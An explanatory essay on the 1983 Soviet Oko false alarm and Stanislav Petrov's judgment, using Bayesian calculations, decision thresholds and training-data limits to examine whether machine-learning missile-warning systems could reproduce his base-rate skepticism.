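# Whether Machine-Learning Warning Systems Can Reproduce Base-Rate Skepticism About Anomalous Alerts

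## The 1983 alert and the dispute over what a machine would have done

Base-rate skepticism means doubting an alert, even when the sensor reports high confidence, because real events of its kind are far rarer than false alerts. In the best-known example, a Soviet satellite system reported shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983 that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false, though he had no proof at the time. He relied partly on a belief about how a nuclear war would begin, which did not come from sensor data. Armed forces are now exploring the use of machine learning, in which programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, to analyze warning data. People who study nuclear risk disagree about whether such a program, in Petrov's place, would have classified the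 alert as false.

### The night of 26 September

The Soviet military had accepted the satellite system, Oko (Russian for "eye"), into service only in December 1982, according to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. The physicist Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that Oko's satellites looked at the Earth's edge, whereas US satellites look down on its whole surface. From high above northern Europe, an Oko satellite could see an American missile against black space once the missile had climbed five or ten miles. Another advantage of the shallow angle was that the air would dim sunlight from clouds or snow on its long path to the sensor. A computer processed the data and issued an assessment, and operators at Serpukhov-15, the closed command center south of Moscow, could also view the sensor images directly.

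Petrov described what happened next in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). A siren sounded, and a red screen showed the word "launch". The system rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". A minute later the siren sounded for a second missile, then for a third, a fourth and a fifth, and the message changed from "launch" to "missile strike". Podvig writes that the crew found no fault in the equipment or software when they checked, but that the visual check did not confirm any launch. Petrov telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. After 23 minutes nothing had exploded, and he knew the alarm had been false.

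The likely cause was sunlight reflected off clouds. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) calculated in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 km up, and in a straight line with the missile fields around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun beyond them when the alarm went off. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the sun, clouds and satellite could line up so that the clouds acted like mirrors. High clouds would have had little air above them to dim the reflected light. Different clouds would have caught the light one after another, which would explain why the launches appeared in sequence. Forden, Podvig and Postol call this explanation a guess, but they note that the Soviet Union apparently began the next year to keep a satellite in a different orbit, where it could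 view the same fields from a second angle. A Soviet commission's finding that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting is compatible with their explanation. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that a program meant to filter out such reflections had failed to do so.

### Petrov's reasons, and where the accounts conflict

Petrov's most often quoted reason for doubting the alert is the small number of missiles. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he told the *Washington Post* in 1999, in an interview that Sweeney (2022) retells in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*. His superiors had taught him to expect a massive strike that would overwhelm Soviet forces at once. He also thought an attack out of the blue was unlikely, even in a tense year. According to Chatham House, the London policy institute, he also reasoned that the United States would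 not have fired from a single base.

Petrov also had reasons to distrust the machine. He knew that the military had hurried Oko into service. Twelve of its satellites had already failed by that night, according to Chatham House, and he had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. The "highest" rating made him suspicious too. He told the BBC that a detected target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that a real one could have passed them all under those conditions. He also told the *Post* that he had a "funny feeling" in his gut. Thirty years later he put the odds that the alert was real at 50-50. Even odds do not favor reporting either an attack or a false alarm, so he presumably also considered the consequences of each mistake.

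The missing confirmation is harder to assess than most retellings suggest. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) mentions that ground-based radar showed nothing unusual. But radar could detect a warhead only after it rose above the horizon, which gave perhaps 15 minutes of warning compared with 30 from the satellites, according to figures from Forden and colleagues. Petrov once said that he called his command two minutes after the alarm, a remark from the Russian news agency TASS quoted in PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020). If so, the radar screens would have been empty then, even if the attack had been real. The operators watching the satellite picture could have told him more, but Petrov gave conflicting accounts of their role. In some interviews he said that the rules forbade him to use what they saw, and in others that their failure to see a launch helped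 him decide. Chatham House says that poor weather prevented a visual check altogether and that other Oko satellites matched the first one's readings. Those matching readings are difficult to reconcile with the explanation that the alarm came from a reflection that depended on one satellite's line of sight.

The accounts also disagree on when Petrov made up his mind. In Physics Today's account, he suspected a false alarm at the first missile and held to that view through the next four, while in the BBC's he decided after all five. The timing matters because a single missile, though an even less plausible opening to a war than five, could also be an accidental launch, with a real warhead on its way. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile for that reason. When the screen shows only one missile, then, the small number is good evidence that no war has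 begun but much weaker evidence that the sensor is wrong.

### What his report could have set off

Podvig's account of Soviet procedure gives Petrov a smaller part than the popular version, in which he alone kept the alarm from leading to nuclear war. The command centers of the early-warning army, the Air Defense Forces and, at the top, the General Staff were all above Serpukhov-15, and only the General Staff could bring in the political leadership. In response to a warning, the leadership would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for transmitting a launch order. Without it, the missile forces were physically unable to carry out such an order. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

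That procedure fits poorly with the BBC's statement that protocol called for nuclear retaliation. Forden suggested that the Soviet Union might have fired by mistake if the sunlight had imitated hundreds of launches, and the procedure makes that less likely, though not impossible. The PIR Center article, by a skeptical Russian author, goes further than Podvig and quotes a retired general, Vasily Lata, who said that Oko was still in trial operation and outside the control loop. Podvig's evidence suggests otherwise, since the alarm apparently reached the General Staff's central command post and the military set up a high-level commission afterwards. All of this is uncertain because hardly any documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are public, and historians work mostly from memoirs and interviews.

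Several writers, including Sweeney, say that Petrov kept the alert from his superiors. According to Podvig's reconstruction, the computer had already sent it up the chain of command, and Petrov's call added a human assessment. If so, a machine doing Petrov's job would have had to report doubts about an alarm that others had already received.

### Scores, thresholds and base rates

A bank's card-fraud filter illustrates the terms needed to follow the dispute about machines. The filter is a classifier, a program trained on labeled examples to assign an input to a category. Here the examples are past purchases that staff have marked as honest or fraudulent. The filter gives each new purchase a score, for example from 0 to 100, and the bank chooses a threshold, such as 90, above which it blocks the card. A false alarm occurs when the filter blocks a customer who is buying shoes on holiday, and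 a miss occurs when a thief's purchase scores 60 and goes through. A lower threshold would catch more thieves but also block more honest customers.

The base rate is the share of all purchases that are fraudulent. Suppose it is one in 10,000, and the filter blocks every fraudulent purchase and one honest purchase in a hundred. Out of 10,000 purchases, the filter will block about 101, and about 100 of those will be honest. A clerk who sees a blocked card should therefore still expect the customer to be honest, even though the filter blocks only 1% of honest purchases.

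The imbalance is greater in missile warning. During 1979 and 1980, US command centers held between 1,500 and 2,000 conferences a year about possible missile launches, according to Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). Officers rated fewer than 100 of these events a year as potentially threatening to North America, and none was an attack.

Oko's reliability rating served as a score of how well a patch of light had passed the program's checks. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the rating reflected the rarity of nuclear attacks or used an attack model, meaning a set of beliefs about what a real attack would look like, such as the number of missiles and their targets. Petrov supplied both himself. The next section presents his reasoning as a calculation.

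### The dispute

At the Valdai forum on 1 October 2026, Vladimir Putin said that any algorithm would have classified the signal as unambiguous grounds for a retaliatory strike, while an experienced officer correctly suspected a fault. Mamrov (2026) reported the remark for the Russian news site Vesti in *Путин, говоря об ИИ в армии, напомнил подвиг советского ракетчика Петрова*. The claim about *any* algorithm is too strong, because a program that followed the Soviet procedure Podvig describes would have withheld the launch order until warheads exploded, regardless of the satellite data.

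Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* makes a more careful version of the argument. It argues that a system trained on the doctrine of the day, perhaps with the help of many imaginary scenarios, would have absorbed the assumption that an incoming attack requires a quick response. An AI-directed control center "would likely" have interpreted the five missiles as an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership, or drawn some other wrong conclusion. The article also says that what AI would have done is "anyone's guess", and allows that very good AI might have shown restraint, perhaps more than some humans. Its prediction depends on what the designers would have put into the training material. Petrov himself had been trained to expect a massive strike, which gave him reason to doubt an alert showing only five missiles.

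Brookings makes the same claim about "a different officer" as it does about the machine, which complicates the comparison. Petrov believed that his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have raised the alarm. The historical record on human skepticism is mixed. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centers of the Soviet missile forces, and Podvig reports that all but one recognized the order as an error and did not follow it. American officers did worse in June 1980. A faulty 47-cent chip made a display at the Strategic Air Command show two incoming missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. Bomber crews started their engines. Direct data from satellites and radars showed officers no attack, yet they took 33 minutes to end the alert. When the fault returned three days later, the crews started their engines again. Podvig concluded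 in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* that the assumptions built into procedures matter more than whether the technology is AI. He wrote that a human operator who cannot work out that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles will not be much help.

Others expect machine learning to reduce false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes programs that would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for odd patterns in sensor readings that indicate a broken instrument. Military projects of this kind already exist. But Agahi distinguishes detecting a launch from judging whether it is a genuine threat, which takes political and military context that an AI system may lack. Most of what Petrov said about the number of missiles concerns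 that judgment.

Oko's failure doesn't show which view is right, because Oko was not a learning system. Engineers had written its checks by hand, and the checks did not account for mirror-like clouds. A classifier trained on enough sunlit clouds, each labeled as harmless, might have given the same light a low score. In September 1983, however, the training data would probably have lacked such examples, and the light resembled a rocket's plume. The system had been in service for nine months, and Forden thinks this may have been the first time in that period that the rare alignment had occurred.

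The five-missile argument looks easier to automate. Chatham House accepts that programmers could write the number of incoming missiles into a warning algorithm, and doubts only that they could foresee every other situation that matters. A rule that dismisses any alert showing five or fewer missiles would have been correct in 1983. It would also dismiss a real strike by a few missiles on the leadership in Moscow, which is the attack Brookings imagines a machine identifying on Petrov's screen.

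## Petrov's reasoning written as a calculation

A rule that dismisses every alert showing five or fewer missiles uses only the count. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, treats the count as one piece of evidence, whose weight depends on the officer's or program's other assumptions. The formula is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20%, for example, is odds of 1 to 4.

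posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability of an attack before anyone considers the evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the attack is real than if the alert is false. For the bank's fraud filter the ratio is 100, so a block raises the odds of fraud from about 1 to 10,000 to about 1 to 100. A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds again, provided its ratio accounts for what the first piece already showed.

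### Three judgments behind one decision

Podvig lists three of Petrov's reasons, and each affects a different term in the formula. Petrov's doubt about a surprise attack lowers the prior probability of an attack. His distrust of the new system raises the probability of an alert when there is no attack. His belief that an attack would not consist of a few missiles lowers the probability of the system reporting five missiles if the attack were real.

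"Nobody starts a war with five missiles" is a claim about the size of an attack, though people often take it to mean that nuclear wars are rare. If a country came under attack every year, always with hundreds of missiles, the base rate would be high, yet an alert showing five would still look wrong. An alert would deserve plenty of doubt if attacks were extremely rare but usually small, but the number five would not add to that doubt. A program with an accurate base rate could therefore still lack the information to flag a five-missile alert as unusual.

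Petrov's remark also covers only half of the likelihood ratio. The other half is how often false alarms show few missiles, and past false alarms have shown both few and many. In October 1979 an American radar mistook a falling rocket body for a single missile from a submarine. A month later a technician put a training tape into a warning computer, and officers' screens showed a large Soviet attack, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* recounts. The missile count could not have exposed that error, because the people who made the tape used the same attack model as the officers watching the screen. The officers doubted the warning because tensions were low and the radars detected nothing.

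The faulty chip of June 1980 randomly replaced zeros with twos in messages reporting the number of incoming missiles, producing both small and large numbers, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980). Officers rejected the data within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the command posts were receiving different numbers, and the display did not follow the sequence that a real launch would produce. They judged the sequence, as Petrov judged the number, against a model of what an attack would look like.

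Soviet designers built the warning system to grade its alarms by the size of the apparent attack, with levels such as "a single target", "a group of targets" and "a massive launch". These levels showed how serious an attack would be if it were real. Nothing in Podvig's description suggests that a small number of targets also made an alarm less credible.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000, that a serious false alarm occurs on 1 night in 1,000, and that the system detects 95% of real attacks. An alert is 950 times as likely on a night with an attack as on a night without one (0.95 divided by 0.001). Multiplying prior odds of about 1 to 100,000 by 950 gives odds of 0.0095 to 1, or a probability of about 0.9% that an alert is real. The system detects nearly every attack and gives a false alarm less than once in two years,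 yet more than 99% of its alerts are false.

The next step accounts for the number of missiles reported. If five or fewer missiles appear in 1% of real attacks and 50% of false alarms, the likelihood ratio is 0.01 divided by 0.5, or one-fiftieth, and the probability of an attack falls to about 1 in 5,300.

If a crisis raises the prior probability of an attack that night a hundredfold, to 1 in 1,000, the probability after the alert alone is about 49%. The count still divides the odds by fifty, which lowers the probability to 1.9%. But if small strikes make up 20% of attacks instead of 1%, the count divides the odds by only two and a half, and the probability in a crisis is about 28%.

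| Chance of attack that night | Share of attacks with five or fewer missiles | After the alert alone | After an alert showing five or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (calm) | 1% | 0.9% | 0.02% (1 in 5,300) |
| 1 in 100,000 (calm) | 20% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 (crisis) | 1% | 49% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 (crisis) | 20% | 49% | 28% |

In calm times, the prior and the false-alarm rate are enough to justify doubting the alert, even without considering how many missiles it reports. In a crisis, the case for doubt depends mainly on the attack model. September 1983 was somewhere between the two, so it is hard to know how much Petrov's reasoning depended on the reported count of five missiles.

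A large missile count is much weaker evidence of an attack than a small count is of a false alarm. On the same assumptions, 99% of attacks and 50% of false alarms show more than five missiles, so seeing more than five only doubles the odds of an attack. In calm times, the probability would rise from 0.9% to about 1.9%. An officer who took Petrov's story to mean that small alerts are false and large ones are real would be wrong about the large ones.

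The example treats the whole episode as one alert, although the siren sounded five times. A program that counted each launch report as independent evidence would multiply the odds of an attack by 950 each time, and its probability of an attack would pass 90% at the second siren. That would be a mistake, because whatever causes one false report is likely to cause another. The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to President Carter, traced three false alarms in two weeks to the same component. After the second, engineers changed a program so that it would recognize a repeat, but it did not immediately recognize the third.

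American procedure crudely allowed for a higher prior in a crisis. NORAD, the US-Canadian command that assessed warnings, in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and a positive indication from any two justified high confidence, according to the analyst Bruce Blair, as quoted in the *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to a paper on accidental war by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Rising tension could therefore take the place of a radar detection. NORAD would also have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor during a crisis as a sign of attack, so a lack of confirmation that would normally reassure an officer could have caused alarm.

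### How the inputs compare with published estimates

The false-alarm rate is the input with the best evidence. Hart and Goldwater counted four conferences in 1979 and 1980 at the threat assessment level, which brings in senior commanders. One concerned real missiles that the Soviet Union had fired in training, and the other three were false alarms. At the level below, officers held 78 conferences about possible threats in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980. They had never held a conference at the highest level, the missile attack conference, which includes the president.

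Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, used a longer series, from 1977 to 1983. In each of those years, the United States had either zero or two threat assessment conferences and between 43 and 255 lower-level ones. Threat assessment conferences averaged a little under one a year, or one about every 430 nights, which is more than twice the rate in the worked example. At that rate, the alert alone gives a probability of about 0.4%.

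The right false-alarm rate depends on what counts as an alert. Lower-level conferences took place on about two nights in five, so learning that one was being held would barely change the estimated probability of an attack. For false alarms serious enough to reach the president, Barrett and colleagues' model gives a median of about one a century across both countries. If a real attack had a 95% chance of producing an alert that reached the president, such an alert would imply about a 26% probability of attack, even with the calm prior. Each round of checking removes false alarms, so the base-rate argument is weaker for a president than for a duty officer. A program that learned how often raw sensor alerts are false would therefore give far too low a probability of attack for alerts that people had already screened.

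Much less evidence supports the prior. For events with no recorded cases, Barrett and colleagues start by treating every probability between zero and one as equally plausible, then update on the number of occasions when the event could have happened and did not. After *n* such occasions, the average estimate is 1 in *n* + 2. About 12,400 nights passed without a nuclear attack between the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 and Petrov's shift, which gives a prior of about 1 in 12,400. That is eight times the figure in the example and would raise the probability after the alert alone to about 7%. There were too few nights to support a lower prior, so a lower one has to come from a judgment about politics.

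As another rough comparison, Barrett and colleagues estimate that the annual chance of either country launching by mistake, in response to a false alarm, has a median of 0.9% and a range from 0.02% to 7%. Half of 0.9% a year is about 1 in 80,000 a night for each country, close to the illustrative prior. However, the estimate leaves out deliberate attacks and rests on very few cases. The model's chance that leaders launch after a grave false warning in calm times averages one in three, and is based on a single event, the Norwegian research rocket that Russian radar detected in 1995. Podvig doubts that the warning activated the Russian leaders' communication network that day. Without that case, the same formula would give one in two.

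*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a study of the US command system, notes that such figures "may be fuzzy" when the evidence is thin. For a single decision, the formula needs only the average of each uncertain quantity. Suppose an officer thinks a new satellite system is equally likely to give a false alarm on 1 night in 100 or on 1 in 10,000. The average is about 1 in 200, because the higher rate dominates, and the alert alone then implies about a 0.2% chance of attack instead of 0.9%. Petrov therefore had reason to doubt the alert simply because he didn't know whether Oko was reliable. Uncertainty about the prior has the opposite effect. If the prior is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, the alert implies about a 4.6% chance of attack.

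Even good performance figures for a classifier depend on unstated base rates. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes a program that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The same program's accuracy is 94% on a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, 86% with the numbers reversed, and 90.7% with the proportions found in Germany. A later section on calibration covers how to correct a classifier's scores when the proportions change.

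### How probable an attack must be before acting

A probability does not determine a decision without the costs of being wrong. Let F be the harm from acting on a false alarm, M the harm from failing to act in a real attack, and p the probability that the attack is real. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not acting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is therefore better when

p / (1 − p) > F / M

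The threshold is 50% if the two harms are equal. It falls to 0.1% if a miss is 999 times worse than a false alarm, and rises to 99.9% if the false alarm is 999 times worse.

Each possible response has its own threshold. Starting a bomber's engines uses some fuel and causes some alarm, while leaving it on the runway in a real attack could mean losing it. With a threshold of 0.1%, the calm alert in the example (0.9%) would justify starting engines, but the same alert with a count of five (0.02%) would not. Hart and Goldwater defended the June 1980 decision to start engines as prudent. Until then, the duty officer at the Strategic Air Command had orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, which amounts to a threshold near zero. Afterwards, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with direct sensor data. In a memo to Carter that Time quoted, Defense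 Secretary Harold Brown distinguished such steps from a launch, promising that no "irretrievable actions" would follow from ambiguous computer information.

For a launch, F is the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake. M includes only what a country loses by not firing back in time, mainly missiles destroyed in their silos and the chance that nobody is left to give the order. It excludes the destruction caused by the incoming warheads, because launching would not stop them. If enough of the force would survive to retaliate later, M is small and the threshold is close to certainty.

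Soviet planners expected heavy losses and thought they could accept them. Podvig cites a document in which the military assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Countries without such confidence in their ability to retaliate have a larger M and a lower threshold. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) predicts that states that fear losing this ability will accept riskier forms of automation. The states most likely to automate warning may therefore also have more reason to act on weaker evidence.

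The missile count affects how much harm an attack would do as well as how likely it is to be real, because five missiles would destroy far less than a thousand would. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, which applies a likelihood-ratio test to war warnings, finds that the test can minimize risk if the warning system indicates an upper limit on the deaths to come. A low count helps set that limit, and it gives even someone who believes the missiles are real a reason to hold back.

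Petrov was deciding what to report, a smaller step than a launch. If he meant his estimate of even odds literally, reporting a fault was justified only if he thought that wrongly reporting an attack was at least as bad as wrongly reporting a fault. Someone would have to specify how bad each error is for a machine in his place, and that person would be making part of the decision in advance.

### What waiting changes

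Besides acting or not acting, a decision-maker can wait for more evidence. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, analyze this option for an intelligence analyst who can warn a leader now or wait until the situation is clearer. In missile warning, waiting helps if it exposes false alarms faster than it uses up the time to respond.

Barrett and colleagues' model can be used to estimate the benefit of waiting. They assume that officers resolve lower-level false alarms in 3.5 minutes on average, and that the share still unresolved after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/3.5). For land-based missiles coming toward Russia, their central estimate leaves 11 minutes for a decision if leaders require both satellite and radar evidence. By then, only about 4% of false alarms would remain unresolved. For a missile from a submarine close to the Russian coast, the central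 estimate is effectively zero minutes, which leaves no time to resolve false alarms.

An alarm becomes more credible the longer it goes without being traced to a fault, since a real attack never would be. In the model, going 11 minutes without finding a fault multiplies the odds of a real attack by about 23. The probability of an attack rises from 0.9% to about 18% for the calm alert, and from 0.02% to about 0.4% for the alert with five missiles. These figures probably exaggerate the effect for serious alarms, which can last far longer than the routine alarms used to calculate the average duration. In January 1978, for example, a Soviet commander ran a radar computer in training mode without telling headquarters, and it showed a missile attack from China. The warning reached the General Staff, and the early-warning army canceled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

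Waiting also moves the threshold. Suppose that it exposes a share *r* of false alarms, and that acting late in a real attack adds a harm D. Acting at once is better than waiting, and then acting if the alarm persists, only when

p / (1 − p) > *r* × F / D

If F and M are equal, the threshold without waiting is 50%. If the harm from delay, D, is a tenth of M and waiting exposes 96% of false alarms, the threshold for acting immediately rises to about 91%. As D approaches zero, that threshold approaches 100%.

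The Soviet procedure worked largely by making D small, since leaders could issue the preliminary command and then wait for explosions. Podvig notes that the threshold for issuing that command was not prohibitively high because it was not itself a launch order. American officers sometimes had much less time. In October 1979, after the false detection of a submarine missile off Oregon, Colonel William Odom told the president's national security adviser that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). That alarm showed only one missile but still led to a threat assessment conference.

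### Small strikes and surprise attacks

The argument from the count depends on the guess that very few attacks start small. If half of them did, a count of five would be equally common in attacks and false alarms, so it would not help an officer tell them apart. The most plausible small attack is a decapitating strike, which aims to kill the leaders or cut their communications before they can order retaliation. There is no historical frequency for such strikes, so 1% and 20% are both guesses.

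The main argument for a low figure is that such a strike would probably fail. The Soviet Union had backup command centers and several ways to transmit a launch order. It also built Perimeter, a system that could send orders to individual silos by rocket if the normal chain of command broke down. Five missiles could have destroyed only a small part of the Soviet arsenal. A literature review by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018) summarizes a similar analysis, which concluded that American forces could not be decapitated and that an attack meant to stun the command system would be massive.

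However, whether an attacker tries a small strike depends on what the attacker believes, and Podvig notes that the Soviet Union never tried to explain its safeguards to the United States. An American planner might have overestimated the chance of success, so survivable forces give only moderate support to the 1% figure. They support restraint more directly through M because, whatever the attacker believed, a country that can retaliate after a small strike loses little by waiting to find out whether the strike is real.

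The low prior also has critics. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* argues that presuming a slow build-up to war has led the US nuclear establishment to neglect the possibility of a surprise first strike, and that one result is complacent training. Podvig sees the same expectation as a safeguard because it let officers dismiss false alarms. Both views can be right. If an attack in calm times were ten times more likely than in the example, the alert alone would imply about a 9% chance of attack, enough to justify much better preparation. Including the count of five missiles would lower that to about 0.2%, which would still be a poor reason to launch.

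### An attacker who knows the rule

The calculation so far has used a fixed likelihood for a small count, but an enemy who knows how the defender reasons can choose that likelihood. Hart and Goldwater raised a version of this problem after the 1980 alarms. They asked whether the controllers, who had quickly recognized the bad data, could have dealt with a real attack "preceded by stray and erroneous data introduced into the system." In that case, dismissing the odd-looking data would have been the wrong response.

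An attacker could exploit the calculation in two ways. One is to make the strike look like a fault. If the imitation is perfect, the evidence is equally probable in a strike or a fault, so the count no longer lowers the odds. The probability of an attack is then what the alert alone gives, 0.9% in calm times and 49% in a crisis. The other way is to cause false alarms for months beforehand. If the defender comes to expect ten times as many, the odds of an attack after the next alert fall to a tenth of what they were. A program that automatically updates its estimate of the false-alarm rate would be especially vulnerable to this.

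However, a first strike small enough to pass for a fault would leave most of the defender's missiles intact and invite the retaliation it was meant to prevent. An attacker could open with five missiles and follow with hundreds, but the later launches would change the count and make the defender recalculate, so the trick would gain a few minutes. Those minutes could matter a great deal for bombers on a runway, but much less for a country that plans to launch only after warheads explode, since it does not need early warning to retaliate. A fixed rule that dismisses small alerts is therefore safer for countries that depend less on early warning.

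### Whether Petrov was lucky

A skeptic can accept all of this and still say that Petrov guessed and happened to be right, and the outcome alone is weak evidence against that view. A false alarm was almost certain if the true probability of an attack was 1 in 5,300, and as likely as not if it was 50%, as Petrov himself estimated. The fact that no missiles arrived therefore favors the lower figure by only about two to one.

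Petrov's estimate of even odds is also much higher than the probability his reasons imply in most rows of the table. An experiment described by the CIA suggests a possible explanation. Subjects read a series of reports and judged how much more likely each event would be if war were coming than if peace would hold. Multiplying a subject's ratios together typically gave odds of 19 to 1 in favor of war, but when the subjects gave an overall judgment, they put the odds at 2 to 1. People can apparently judge each piece of evidence sensibly and still fail to combine those judgments correctly. Petrov may have done the same, though an estimate he gave thirty years later can't establish what he believed that night.

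A machine can easily multiply the weights together, but checking that they are correct is harder. The record of skeptical officers is not enough to check them. None of the alerts that American and Soviet officers dismissed turned out to be a nuclear attack, so a program that dismissed every alert, whatever appeared on the screen, would have the same perfect record.

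## Training a warning system without examples of a real attack

A program trained on the record of past alerts would learn to dismiss every alert. Training adjusts a classifier until its scores fit the labels on its examples as closely as possible. Every alert of a nuclear missile attack so far has the label "no attack", so the best fit is a score of zero for every input. Such a program would have been right about Petrov's alert of five missiles, but it would give the same score to an alert of a thousand, because training on examples with only one label would not teach it to use the missile count.

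To teach a program to tell a real attack from a false alarm, designers need examples of attacks. There has never been a nuclear missile war, so they have to take those examples from something else.

### Why the record contains no attacks

Nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile at an enemy. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, but it used aircraft, and no country had a missile-warning satellite until long afterward. Horowitz and colleagues therefore write that there is "zero actual data" on which signs would reliably reveal an imminent preemptive attack. They add that preparations are also ambiguous, because a country getting ready to strike first might look much like one getting ready to retaliate against an attack it expects.

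Even a real attack might not provide training examples, because a large one could destroy the sensors, the archives and the people who would label the data. Surviving archives are therefore more likely to come from countries that were never attacked, so a record with no attacks in it is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. False alarms are better documented, but hardly any documents on the Soviet ones are public. Rivals also have little reason to share sensor data, so each country can probably train only on its own.

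One attack would also be a poor guide to the next, since weapons change and attackers try to avoid doing what the defender expects. *Report on Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection Workshop* (Borders, Glenski and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem in detecting secret nuclear weapons programs, where there are few known cases and adversaries may disguise their work. Participants in one session of the workshop concluded that relying on data without expert knowledge would lead to "spectacular failures in the wild". The Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2024) lists a lack of good-quality data among the factors that affect the adoption of AI in nuclear forces more broadly.

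### What a program learns from invented attacks

Designers can add simulated attacks to the training data, but the program will then learn their assumptions about what an attack looks like. Suppose they combine 1,000 simulated attacks with 1,000 false alarms and, as in the earlier worked example, 1% of the attacks and half of the false alarms show five or fewer missiles. The data then contain 510 small alerts, of which ten are attacks, so a well-trained program will give a small alert about a 2% chance of being an attack, which resembles Petrov's judgment. If the designers instead make 20% of the attacks small, the program will learn a figure of about 29%.

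The designers also choose how common attacks are in the training data. If they simulate 100 attacks instead of 1,000, and one of the 100 is small, the probability that a small alert signals an attack falls to 0.2%. Engineers can correct an artificial attack frequency after training if they have a realistic one, as the next section explains. Correcting the share of attacks that are small would also require a realistic figure, which nobody has.

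Official beliefs can enter the data unintentionally. During the Cold War, the KGB developed VRYAN, a computer program that compared Soviet and American strength and was supposed to show leaders when only a preemptive strike could prevent decisive American superiority. According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to submit information that fitted the leaders' existing view of American intentions. The program's assessments then reinforced that view, and the leaders, many of them engineers, may have trusted the output more because it was numerical. Simulated attacks could introduce the same beliefs into a trained classifier, although VRYAN itself was not one.

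Fear of missing an attack could have a similar effect. Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that Chinese officials worried more about missing an attack than about a false alarm. Designers who share that worry have good reason to simulate many attacks, including faint and unusual ones. Jamestown's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes Chinese optimism that AI can distinguish real alarms from false ones, and argues that this optimism could undermine the requirement that two different kinds of sensor agree. All the examples of real nuclear-attack alarms used to train such an AI would have to be substitutes.

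### Launches, wars and exercises

Missile tests and space launches provide real examples of rockets in flight. A program trained on these and on examples of sunlit clouds could learn one part of Petrov's judgment, his doubt that the light was a missile at all. It can also use tests to learn a base rate for single launches, none of which has so far been the start of a nuclear war. The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 is a useful example because the radar correctly detected a rocket in flight.

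Missile tests contain no information about the size or purpose of a first strike. A typical test involves one missile or a few. If designers labeled tests as attacks to make up for the missing data, the program would learn that attacks are small, whereas Petrov's superiors had taught him that an attack would be large.

Data from conventional wars, such as Iraq's missile attacks on Israel in 1991 or Iran's in 2024, include hostile launches. They can show how a salvo develops over several minutes and what a sensor network records when many missiles fly at once. This would help a program judge whether a sequence of reports is physically plausible, as American officers did in June 1980. But a government can fire a few conventional missiles to punish or warn an enemy it doesn't expect to destroy, whereas a nuclear first strike has to destroy the weapons the enemy would use to retaliate. If a fifth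 of the attacks in the conventional data were small, a program trained on them would learn the 20% assumption from the earlier table, which greatly weakens the argument from the count.

Exercises are closer in subject, but they reflect their planners' idea of an attack. In November 1979 a training tape caused a false alarm, and a program that had learned from such tapes what an attack looks like would probably have given that alarm a very high score. Exercises may be more useful as examples of harmless activity. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed its command procedures in Able Archer 83, and the Soviet Union allegedly raised the readiness of some forces for fear that the exercise was cover for a strike. Records of many such exercises, all labeled "no attack", could teach a program that alarming preparations usually do not lead to an attack.

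### Simulating physics and sampling rare events

Computer models of flight, heat and sunlight can generate as many launches and reflections as designers want. Engineers could in principle have simulated the reflection behind Petrov's alarm before it happened, if they had considered that clouds can reflect sunlight. Borders and colleagues warn that simulated or staged data cannot include every way of acquiring a bomb and always differ from the conditions in which people will use the program. In missile warning, physical simulations can help a program recognize false alarms and the flight of real missiles. They cannot show how many missiles an enemy would launch, because the designer chooses that number.

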